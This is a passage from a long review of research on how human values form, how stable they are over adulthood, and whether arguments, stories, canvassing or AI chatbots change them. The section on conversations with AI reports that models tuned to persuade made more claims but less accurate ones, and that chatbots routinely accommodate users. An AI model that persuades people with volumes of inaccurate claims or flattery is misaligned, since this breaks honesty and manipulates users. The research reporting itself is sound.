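De Font Reaulx defends a similar position in slides from 2026, and adds that people can revise what they want without any new reward. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. This idea accounts for two cases that shard theory has trouble explaining, the mushroom and the woman who regrets how she treated her school friend.

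It is less clear what the reward is evidence of, because if rewards build a person's values, there seems to be nothing to discover beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but whom readers can still learn more about and be wrong about. De Font Reaulx says basic value is whatever quantity in the mind drives motivation in proportion to its size. Someone who lives for holiness has such a quantity, whether or not anything is holy. That makes the idea coherent, but experiments would still have to find the quantity and show that it differs from an ordinary learned forecast.

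### The objection from behaviour genetics

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory treats people too much like blank slates. Twin studies find that genes account for a good part of the differences in people's values, while growing up in the same home usually accounts for little. Miller added that genetic influence often grows with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. One might expect it to fall if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience did everything else.

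Pope replied that the genes for reward circuits may differ between people. He pointed out that breeders could not have produced tame foxes unless foxes varied in this way. Suppose a smile is worth 1 to Tom but only 0.4 to his classmate Sam. Under the learning rule, after ten smiles each, Tom's V is 0.89 and Sam's is 0.36. But Tom will probably share more often because he enjoys it more, so he may have had twenty smiles by the time Sam has had five. Tom's V would then be 0.99 and Sam's 0.27. A twin study would find that what the boys learned was heritable, even though neither of them inherited a value.

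This view also suggests why heritability might rise with age. Byrnes thinks people try different ways of living and keep the ones that suit their inborn rewards, and adults can try more of these ways than children can. Some rewards also change with development, as sexual ones do at puberty.

Byrnes uses the same approach to explain why parents seem to make so little difference. If a child enjoys defiant thoughts, the enjoyment rewards each one immediately, perhaps 3,000 times a day. His parents praise him a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing because they can't see his thoughts, and he may find the praise embarrassing. The numbers are only illustrative, but they make it plausible that a child could learn constantly and still not learn what his parents intended.

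Defenders of shard theory can also point out that twin studies compare people within one culture, so they miss whatever nearly everyone in that culture learns. These replies reconcile the theory with the twin studies, but they do so by making it fit almost any result. Pope says that the theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism, so ordinary heritability estimates can't count in its favour either. Miller's other complaint, that shard theorists say little about which problems human drives evolved to solve, still stands. Without such an account, it is hard to predict which rewards are inborn. A more demanding test would measure how rewarding two-year-olds find a smile and check whether this predicts how highly they rank benevolence twenty years later.

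## How much values change in adult life

The Bennington women adopted liberal politics at about twenty and mostly kept them into their sixties, though they must have met many new people and arguments in between. Researchers disagree about how typical this is. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) contrasts an "age stability" hypothesis, that adults' values stay much the same, with a "situational influence" hypothesis, that values keep changing in response to new events and experiences.

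How much adults change their values also affects how we explain change in whole societies. If people's views settle by early adulthood, public opinion shifts mainly as older people die and younger ones with different views grow up, but if adults keep changing their views, it can shift within a few years.

### Telling a change of mind from a noisy answer

Someone who answers a survey question differently after two years may have changed her mind, but she may also have misread the question or never had a clear opinion. Two answers aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three answers from each person. They took 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. It interviewed each group three times, about two years apart.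 The questions cover attitudes and habits, such as views on abortion and how often people go to church, so the answers are only indirect evidence about values.

Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how a person arrives at an answer, y, at time t:

Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here v is whatever influences the answer on the day, such as a news story, a conversation or a mistake in filling in the form, and U is a baseline that doesn't change during the study. Under active updating, each answer starts from the last one, so an influence carries over into later answers, whereas under settled dispositions its effect is gone before the next interview.

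Suppose Ann says how far the government should reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 to 7. She answers 2 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. If she has changed her mind, our best guess for 2010 is 6, and her first answer tells us nothing more. If she has a fixed baseline, both answers are equally good clues to it, and our best guess is their average, 4. Ann's third answer will contain noise too, so it can't decide the matter alone. With thousands of people, researchers can estimate how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

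predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

φ is the weight on the latest answer. It is 0.5 if the two earlier answers predict the third equally well, and it approaches 1 as the latest answer makes the first one redundant. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third at all, and is near 0 if people answer at random. α is a constant. With α at 0, β at 1 and φ at 0.6, the prediction for Ann is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, much closer to the settled guess than to the updating one.

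For 75 of the 183 questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. One of the higher ones, 0.62, was for whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes were noise, about half of these people, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. This seems slightly too low, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people had really changed and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance. Even 37 people would be under 2% of the sample.

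Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a method that uses the pattern of all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71% and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Among the questions that all three groups answered, the settled model fitted better in every group for 69. The updating model did so for only three, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

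Habits may last better than opinions because other people help maintain them. A man who starts going to church makes friends there who expect him the next Sunday. Kiley and Vaisey also found more updating in party affiliation than in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. People also appeared to update their confidence in the executive branch, which had a φ of 0.95 in the group interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. But a new president had taken office after the first interview, so they were judging a different government.

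Age made less difference to updating than the idea of formative years suggests. Of the 108 questions with some sign of updating, 86 showed no consistent difference between younger and older adults. On a few, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, the signs of updating disappeared after age 30. On whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more, perhaps because the question had become a practical one for them.

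These results are strong evidence that most changes in people's answers don't reflect a change of mind, but weaker evidence that adults hardly change. Random errors in people's answers push φ towards 0.5, which hides some real updating. The constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone in the same direction, so the 2020 method would miss an entire population becoming more cautious. Four years is also a short time. If 1% of people made a lasting change on some question every two years, and they were different people each time, a quarter would have changed after fifty years.

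### Following the same people for longer

Studies that measure values directly, and over longer periods, also find that people who hold a value more strongly than others mostly continue to do so. In *Stability and change in values*, Jin (2010) combined the longitudinal studies then available and found that this rank-order stability rises with age and peaks late in emerging adulthood (roughly eighteen to the late twenties).

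Later studies broadly agree. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, from age 15 to 18. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 864 Americans aged 18 to 63 about values such as materialism and duty to one's group.

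| People | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Adults in their twenties | 4 years | 0.69 on average |
| The same adults, later | 4 years | 0.77 on average |
| Americans aged 18 to 63 | 3 years | 0.54 to 0.75, depending on the value |
| Dutch people aged 16 and over | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

The figures come from different questionnaires, so small differences between rows mean little, but the contrast between the teenagers and the adults in their twenties is large enough to take seriously. The teenagers' average priorities also changed, with dominance over others and care for nature becoming more important, and benevolence, excitement and pleasure becoming less important.

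For *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. They describe people's priorities as highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at age 50 and became less stable after that.

The Dutch figure of 0.44, from Leijen and colleagues, is not far below the 0.53 they found between neighbouring waves. Under the updating model, in which all movement is lasting change, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.53⁶, or 0.02, over the six steps between the first and last of their seven waves. Under the settled model, in which all movement is noise around fixed baselines, it would have stayed at 0.53 however long the researchers waited. The actual figure is much closer to the settled model's prediction, but the drop from 0.53 to 0.44 suggests some lasting change.

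That change was greater among the young. The correlation between answers given twelve years apart was 0.34 for Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, and 0.47 for baby boomers. But there were only 106 Millennials, and their values may have been less settled because of their age or something particular to their generation.

Personality traits show a similar pattern. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, estimated that rank-order stability over about seven years rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a larger synthesis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, combined data on 178,503 people from studies published since 2005 and found that stability rose little after age 25. But Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the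 Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found that stability rises and then falls again in later life, so the question is still open.

Even stable traits can change a great deal over a lifetime. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in adolescence and fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Squaring the corrected figure suggests that people's trait levels as teenagers account for only about 10% of the differences in those traits near retirement.

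Whether values are more or less stable than traits is unclear. Jin found values more stable, but in Thalmayer and colleagues' American sample, traits had correlations of 0.68 to 0.84 over three years, slightly higher than those for values. A group's average can also change while its members keep the same rank order. In Bleidorn's synthesis, emotional stability rose throughout life. We can't assume that values change with it, because emotional stability is the one trait with no reliable link to any of Schwartz's values.

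### Growing older or being born earlier

The gap in values between older and younger people in one-off surveys could come from ageing or from differences between generations. Leijen and colleagues' Dutch study separates the two well for hedonism. Each younger generation cared more about pleasure than the one before, but no generation's average changed in twelve years, so the gap in hedonism seems to come from differences between generations.

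Other values changed with time. Security became more important to Millennials, Generation X and baby boomers, and stimulation became less important to all three. The changes were largest among Millennials. Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences between age groups are mainly generational, but that values also change somewhat as people age, mostly in young adulthood.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch survey up to 2019 and found few differences between generations. They also found that universalism became more important to people throughout adult life. Leijen and colleagues had included only the 1,599 people who answered in every wave, a group older than the original sample. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, divided them into ten birth groups instead of four, allowed for economic growth and unemployment, and measured values with partly different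 questions. Because these two careful analyses of one survey disagree so much, neither is a secure basis for estimating how much of the age gap is generational.

A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so researchers who compare people born in the same year at two different ages are also comparing two different years. Any change in people's values may reflect events between those years as well as ageing. Even with a larger sample, researchers can separate the effects of ageing, generation and historical events only by making an assumption about at least one of them.

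The strongest case for continued change comes from Germany. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two panels of people born between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. Their conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, an effect size of about 0.4. Their openness to change fell during their thirties and then returned to its starting level. The other panel followed 7,833 people from the general population, from an average age of about 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016. Most of the change happened between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Among those without higher education, self-enhancement fell from about 3.2 to 2.9 on a four-point scale.

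Because people in each panel were about the same age, generational differences can't explain these changes, though events such as the financial crisis might. A greater problem is that the general survey measured conservation with only two questions, about the importance of a happy relationship and of having children. People naturally rate these more highly at 40 than at 21, so their answers are little evidence of whether they had come to care more about tradition or social order.

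Some other changes are very slow. Thalmayer and colleagues measured unmitigated self-interest, their term for treating personal interest as the main source of good in life. It fell by 0.26 points a year on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation between people was 13.4 points, so a person changing at that rate would take about 52 years to move by one standard deviation.

### What moves adults

Adults' values may stay stable partly because their lives do. In the learning rule for reward, expectations stop changing once they match the rewards a person receives. An accountant who keeps the same job, marriage and friends for twenty years may keep the same values because little has happened to change them. We would learn more by studying people whose lives have been disrupted.

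*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, a course of education, an intervention or a period of time. The average effect size was 0.33, but results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what any one study found.

| What happened between measurements | Values affected | Effect size |
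|---|---|---|
| War or terrorist attack | Conservation | 0.94 |
| Regional economic change | Conservation | 0.79 |
| Regional economic change | The other three groups | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| Deliberate intervention | Self-transcendence, self-enhancement | About 0.50 |
| Education | All four groups | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Emigration | All except self-transcendence | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| Time alone | All four groups | 0.28 to 0.46 |

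Values changed about as much with time alone as they did with most of the events. Education and emigration also take time, so much of the change found in studies of them might have happened anyway. The reported effects seem to measure how far values moved, regardless of direction. Pop and David did not predict a direction, and every effect is positive, even for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. If the effects ignore direction, random variation would add to the average instead of cancelling out, and even people whose values had not changed would appear to have changed a little.

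War and economic upheaval stand out. It makes sense that people who have lost their safety would care more about security. But the figure for war comes from three samples, which included children as well as adults, and the figure for economic change comes from two. These samples suggest that large shocks can change values, but there are too few of them to estimate by how much.

Emigration had small average effects on people's values, based on three or four samples for each group of values. This is surprising if people take over their values from others, because moving to another country replaces a person's neighbours, employers and often language. One possible reason is that people choose to move partly because the new country already suits them. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a similar pattern among police trainees in England, who seemed to further develop the values that had drawn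 them to the job. Another possible reason is that many migrants live among people from home. The averages also don't show whether migrants' values became closer to those of their new country, or how they would have changed if the migrants had stayed.

Deliberate interventions did better, though the figure for self-enhancement comes from only three samples. Pop and David call for follow-up measurements because nobody knows how long people keep their new priorities. There is more evidence on personality. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 studies of therapy and other interventions, and found that traits changed by about 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most. A patient who becomes less anxious may sleep better and be easier to live with while keeping the same values, though she may find it easier to act on them.

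Ordinary events may also change people's values. Kiley and Vaisey found that only a small proportion of people made lasting changes in their views on the ideal number of children and on whether children should obey or think for themselves. They suggest that becoming a parent may cause these changes, which are the kind L. A. Paul has in mind.

### How societies change when people mostly do not

Kiley and Vaisey report that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Public opinion can change this much even if no individual changes their mind.

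Suppose 60% of the adults in a country hold some view, and only 20% of those who come of age hold it. Every year 2% of adults die and young people take their places. If the people who die are typical of the older population, the view loses 60% of 2% and gains 20% of 2%, so support falls by 0.8 percentage points a year. After thirty years it is down to 36%:

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36

Hedonism in the Netherlands may be changing because younger generations are replacing older ones. If younger generations continue to value pleasure more than older ones do, the country's average will rise as older people die, even if no individual comes to value it more.

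With 2% of adults replaced each year, generational replacement can't move opinion by more than two points a year, even if everyone who dies held the view and no newcomer does. The fall in support for banning interracial marriage, about 40 points in 30 years, is within that limit. If opinion moves faster, some adults must be changing their minds, or migration must be changing who lives in the country.

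Same-sex marriage is the issue on which adults most clearly changed their attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of updating on all six of their questions about gay rights. Between 2006 and 2014, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage, as did some Republicans, and the issue was constantly in the news. Kiley and Vaisey think this attention led more people than usual to reconsider. Few issues can get this much attention at the same time, which would help explain why such cases are rare.

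They contrast this with the legalisation of marijuana. Opinion on that also shifted considerably, but individuals gave much the same answers each time. They therefore attribute the shift mainly to generational replacement. Their follow-up weakens this contrast, because people in at least one of the three groups also updated their views on marijuana.

Neither case shows that people's values changed. A woman who began to support same-sex marriage in 2012 may have cared about fairness and family life for decades. She may have learned that her nephew was gay, or concluded that gay couples wanted the same things from marriage as she did. If so, her attitude changed because she applied those values to people she had previously left out.

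## Whether arguments and stories change what people value

Most research on persuasion measures attitudes, which can change without any change in values. A woman who came to support same-sex marriage in 2012, for example, may only have applied values she had held for decades. In a much smaller group of experiments, researchers have tried to change values directly.

### Experiments aimed at values

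The social psychologist Milton Rokeach began such experiments at Michigan State University in the 1960s. His students ranked a list of values by importance, and many put freedom high and equality low. *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972) reports that Rokeach then told the students that this ranking meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and that opponents of civil rights showed the largest gap between the two values. A student who thought of himself as fair-minded would be uncomfortable to find that his answers resembled those of civil rights opponents, and he could relieve the discomfort by moving equality up the list. Rokeach called the method self-confrontation.

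Rokeach reported that, more than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher than a comparison group did. They were also more likely to answer a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The letter is better evidence than a second questionnaire, since the students had no obvious reason to connect it with the experiment. But Brown tried other versions of the argument, and one raised the rank of equality over six weeks without changing attitudes to civil rights. Someone who has come to care more about equality should judge at least some policies differently, so the students who heard that version may only have learned which ranking looks better.

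Self-confrontation can affect behavior as well as how people rank their values. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, had found that people who succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, compared with people who failed. They randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation based on this difference, to a group discussion or to no treatment. The self-confrontation group lost more weight, which people can't do just by changing their answers on a questionnaire. But their values may not have changed first, since they may just have wanted to be like the people who succeeded.

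Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 later experiments that used Schwartz's theory. They distinguish making a value more accessible, so that it comes to mind easily, from making it more important to the person. A song may make someone think about pleasure for an hour without making pleasure matter more to her. If she fills in a values questionnaire during that hour, her answers will look the same whether pleasure has become more important to her or only more accessible.

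Most of the experiments found changes, which were small to medium on average. In one, Gregory Maio and his colleagues showed 175 British students a made-up ranking of values that supposedly came from their peers. The students compared it with their own, read a short essay in favour of the value at the top, and wrote about why their peers might admire it. They then rated that value higher and the values opposite it on Schwartz's circle lower, although nobody had argued against those values. But the task told the students which answer their peers approved of, so some of the change may have been compliance.

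Sharon Arieli and her colleagues tested a half-hour programme on Israeli students. The students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, went through a checklist of common helpful acts, described a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Four weeks later they still rated self-transcendence higher than before, with an effect size of 0.43. Only 29 students did the programme in that experiment, so the margin of error is about as large as the effect.

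Stories can also change how people rate their values. Anna Döring and a colleague showed German teenagers scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives away his savings and goes to live in the Alaskan wilderness, while other teenagers did a puzzle. Those who watched the scenes came to rate universalism higher (d = 0.40) and conservation lower (d = 0.53). The researchers did not check whether these changes lasted.

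Only two of the reviewed studies, Arieli's and a Japanese experiment, provide evidence on whether changes last. In the Japanese experiment, women students imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value. Their ratings rose, but three months later the rise remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* suggests that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced two of these. The two experiments had fewer than 200 participants between them, nearly all participants across the reviewed studies were students, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that fail. Researchers can change how people rate their values in the short term, but there is little evidence that the changes last.

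### Values that people have never had to defend

Half an hour can change someone's rating of a value she has held since childhood. Maio and the psychologist James Olson suggest this happens because values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. People seldom have to defend them and so have few reasons ready. In *Values with Greg Maio*, a podcast interview, Maio says we have a "low cognitive arsenal" for explaining our values, although most of us agree on abstract principles such as equality.

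In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested the idea by asking some students to analyse their reasons for holding certain values, and others to give reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Analysing their reasons caused the first group to change their ratings of the values. In a second experiment, the ratings changed only if the researchers had not given the students supporting reasons, so a shortage of reasons seems to be the cause.

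Haidt's dumbfounded participants also ran out of reasons, but they kept saying that incest was wrong. The two results can both be true, because a strong feeling may sustain a judgment after people run out of reasons for it, and people can rate the importance of equality a point lower without giving it up.

A third experiment by Maio and Olson makes it less clear that the new ratings were an improvement. Among students who tend to adjust their behaviour to the people around them, ratings made after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than the earlier ratings did. These students may have reported whatever they had just managed to justify, which isn't always what they care about.

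If people hold their values without reasons, those values should be easy to attack, and practice in defending them should help. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, had some students build a case for equality before reading a message against it. The message persuaded these students less than it persuaded students who had not prepared. This account, like Haidt's, therefore predicts that arguments work best on people who have never thought about the matter.

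### Campaigns and conversations on the doorstep

Outside the laboratory, most attempts at persuasion have very little effect. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns, which used methods such as leaflets, phone calls and home visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Some campaigns shifted voters contacted months before the election, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. Party loyalty makes this a hard test of persuasion, since a voter who knows a candidate's party already has most of what she needs to decide.

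In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested a method that activists call deep canvassing. Their three experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. They argue that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, because changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake and might make them feel manipulated. A canvasser who listens without judging reduces that threat, and a story gives the voter less to argue with than a claim does.

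The first experiment concerned immigrants living in the country without permission. A canvasser knocked without warning and asked the voter for her opinion on a policy and what considerations she saw on each side. He told her about an immigrant he knew, or about himself if he was one, and asked about her own experience with immigrants. Then he asked her to describe a time when someone had shown her compassion when she needed it. If she said something hostile about immigrants, he did not object, but kept asking questions that might lead her to draw her own conclusion from the stories. He waited until near the end to correct common misconceptions and explain why he supported the policy. Finally, he asked whether the conversation had changed her mind, and why.

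Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned other voters to a shorter conversation with the same corrections and arguments but without the stories. A third group had a one-minute chat about something else. All three groups answered surveys that they had no reason to connect with the visit.

| Conversation | Effect compared with the one-minute chat (d) |
|---|---|
| Stories and arguments | 0.08 |
| Arguments only | 0.02, which could be chance |

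The first effect was still present three to six months later, but it was small. A random voter from the story group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 52 times in 100. On average, voters in the story group strongly supported 33% of the policies in the survey, compared with 29% in the comparison group. The estimate includes people who came to the door but soon ended the conversation. Kalla and Broockman estimated an effect of 0.12 among those who really took part.

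The conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes on average and the others lasted 5, so the extra time or attention may account for some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment. That experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, found the same effect of 0.08 when voters only watched other people's stories on video, so voters need not tell a story of their own. In the third experiment, phone conversations had an effect of 0.04. But only the first experiment compared stories with arguments alone, and none tested stories without arguments.

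The canvassers assumed that voters already valued compassion, so they tried to bring it to mind and connect it with immigrants rather than give voters a new value. The results fit this, since the effect was largest on a survey item about compassion. The surveys measured views of immigrants and immigration policy, so they can't show whether anyone also became more compassionate towards other groups, such as prisoners or drug users. The most natural reading is that the canvassing produced a lasting change of attitude by drawing on a value the voters already held.

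### Conversations with AI

Researchers can use AI chatbots to repeat a persuasive conversation thousands of times and vary one feature of it. In three large experiments published in 2025, 19 AI models tried to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. The successful methods led the models to give more information but made that information less accurate.

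*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
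|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and in their coaching they practised against the AI that had beaten them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies, the number of claims fell to about 12 and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate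 claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

This partly supports the view that people respond to reasons, since more information persuaded them more. But they seem not to have checked the information, which counts against that view. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' impression that the persuader had made things up. More claims may work because each adds a little, because one of them suits the listener, or because a long list makes a case look strong. The third explanation involves hardly any reasoning about the issue.

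Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' shift had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers tested AI on charitable giving, its advantage over canvassers was also undetectable a few months later. If opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, 1.9 points is an effect size of roughly 0.06, close to what remained of the effect of the doorstep conversations about immigrants. A single conversation of either kind seems to have a very small lasting effect.

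The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results about stories. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and paid volunteers discussing policy may be less defensive than people interrupted at home by a stranger who wants to talk about immigrants.

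In a randomised comparison reported in *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), an older chatbot tried to persuade Americans that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys. Depending on the group, it appealed to the good of society, moral duty or emotion, or used a story, while a comparison group wrote a paragraph about their own view. All four approaches worked at first. After seven weeks, only the story group differed significantly from its starting point, but its effect size (0.22) was close to that of the appeal to the good of society (0.19). After eighteen weeks, the figures were 0.24 and 0.25.

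Sheen concludes that conversations with AI can produce long-term change. After eighteen weeks, support in the four groups combined had risen from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale, while support in the comparison group had barely changed. However, the difference in change between the four groups and the comparison group was small enough to be chance at both seven and eighteen weeks. Only 350 of the original 632 people were left by week eighteen, so the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

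Moral questions might be different, since people often think they should work these out for themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked whether people follow an AI's moral advice because of the reasons it gives or simply because the advice came from the AI. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants gave their opinion, used a chatbot for a while, and then read its advice to take the higher price. Some read sensible reasons, and others read absurd ones, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated. A third group read no reasons, only the recommendation and a summary of the dilemma.

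Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons. Across those two groups, answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and ignore it if something is plainly wrong with it.

The dilemma is a weak test of reasons in general because everyone can see why a person might want another $100. Participants therefore learned little from the sensible reasons, and even the bare recommendation included the fact that the online price was higher. Advice that raised a consideration people had overlooked might have had more effect. The experiment also found only a small shift in judgements about one sale, which doesn't show that anyone came to value money more than keeping promises.

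In an earlier experiment with the same dilemma, the chatbot first gave some participants ridiculous advice on other problems. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Those participants trusted it much less, yet its later advice about the laptop influenced them just as much. Flattery may not matter much either. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examined spoken conversations and found that the AI nearly always accommodated the user in some way. This affected how people felt about the conversation but not whether they changed their opinions.

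These studies offer little evidence about what happens when people talk to the same system every day. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments used a single encounter, often just one message, and almost none measured the thinking behind a change of opinion. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents data from people who discussed one topic with a chatbot over four weeks, a design that could show whether small shifts add up.

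### Arguments that fit the listener's values

Another way to persuade people is to appeal to what they already value. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* describes an experiment that the mathematician Fredrik Jansson led with 375 Americans. Participants reported their values and took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. Then they read short arguments based either on care and fairness or on loyalty, authority and respect for tradition. Arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while those from loyalty, authority and tradition moved only conservatives. Participants' values were a better predictor than their politics of which arguments moved them.

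The researchers think this imbalance helps explain why many societies become more liberal over time. If one set of arguments can persuade everybody and the other only half the population, opinion should drift towards the conclusions of the first. But that drift would be liberal only if care and fairness mostly favour liberal positions. An opponent of abortion can also argue from care for the unborn child, and an opponent of high taxes can argue from fairness. One experiment with short texts is also weak evidence for an explanation of decades of history.

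In this explanation, people's values stay the same and determine which arguments persuade them. A country's policies could become much more liberal while its citizens still cared about the same things. The finding may also explain why appeals to compassion worked in door-to-door conversations, since nearly everyone gives compassion some weight.

Telling people that an issue is a moral one adds little to an argument's persuasiveness by itself. In *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy*, 4,488 people watched animated videos. Some versions stated that replacing fossil fuels was a matter of right and wrong, because burning them harms innocent people or contaminates nature. All the versions were persuasive, and much of the effect remained after three weeks, but the explicit moral claims did not clearly make the videos more persuasive.

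### Megan Phelps-Roper and the three stages of argument

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the argument. In *Can Arguments Change Minds?* (2023), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes points out that in ordinary life people go through two stages before they consider an argument's content. The first is attention, when they come across the argument and notice it among everything else competing for their time. The second is trust, when they judge whether the speaker is honest and competent enough to be worth hearing. Only then do they weigh the reasons and perhaps change their minds. A good argument may therefore convince nobody because people never noticed it or didn't trust the speaker.

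Dutilh Novaes applies this to Megan Phelps-Roper's departure from the Westboro Baptist Church. Passers-by had shouted at her on picket lines since she was a child, which only confirmed what the church taught her about outsiders. On Twitter, she had longer exchanges with people she would otherwise have avoided. One was David Abitbol, who ran a Jewish blog. He argued with her but also joked and asked questions. They were friendly when they met at one of her pickets, and by then he had her attention and some of her trust.

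Abitbol asked Phelps-Roper about a church sign that demanded the death penalty for gay people. He reminded her that Jesus had said only a person without sin should cast the first stone. She answered that the church was just preaching, and he replied that it was asking the government to cast the stones. He also mentioned that her mother had had a son outside marriage, and said her mother could never have repented if the state had executed her for it. Phelps-Roper had no answer, and she stopped carrying that sign.

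A rival explanation is that she left only because her trust shifted from the church to people outside it. She had made friends there, among them the man she later married, who gave her somewhere to go. Lofland and Stark's converts joined a religion as they came to accept their friends' opinions, and she may have left one by the same process. New elders had also taken control of the church and treated her mother harshly, which gave her a reason to leave that had nothing to do with Twitter. If so, she happened to be thinking about Abitbol's argument as her loyalties shifted, but it did not cause the change.

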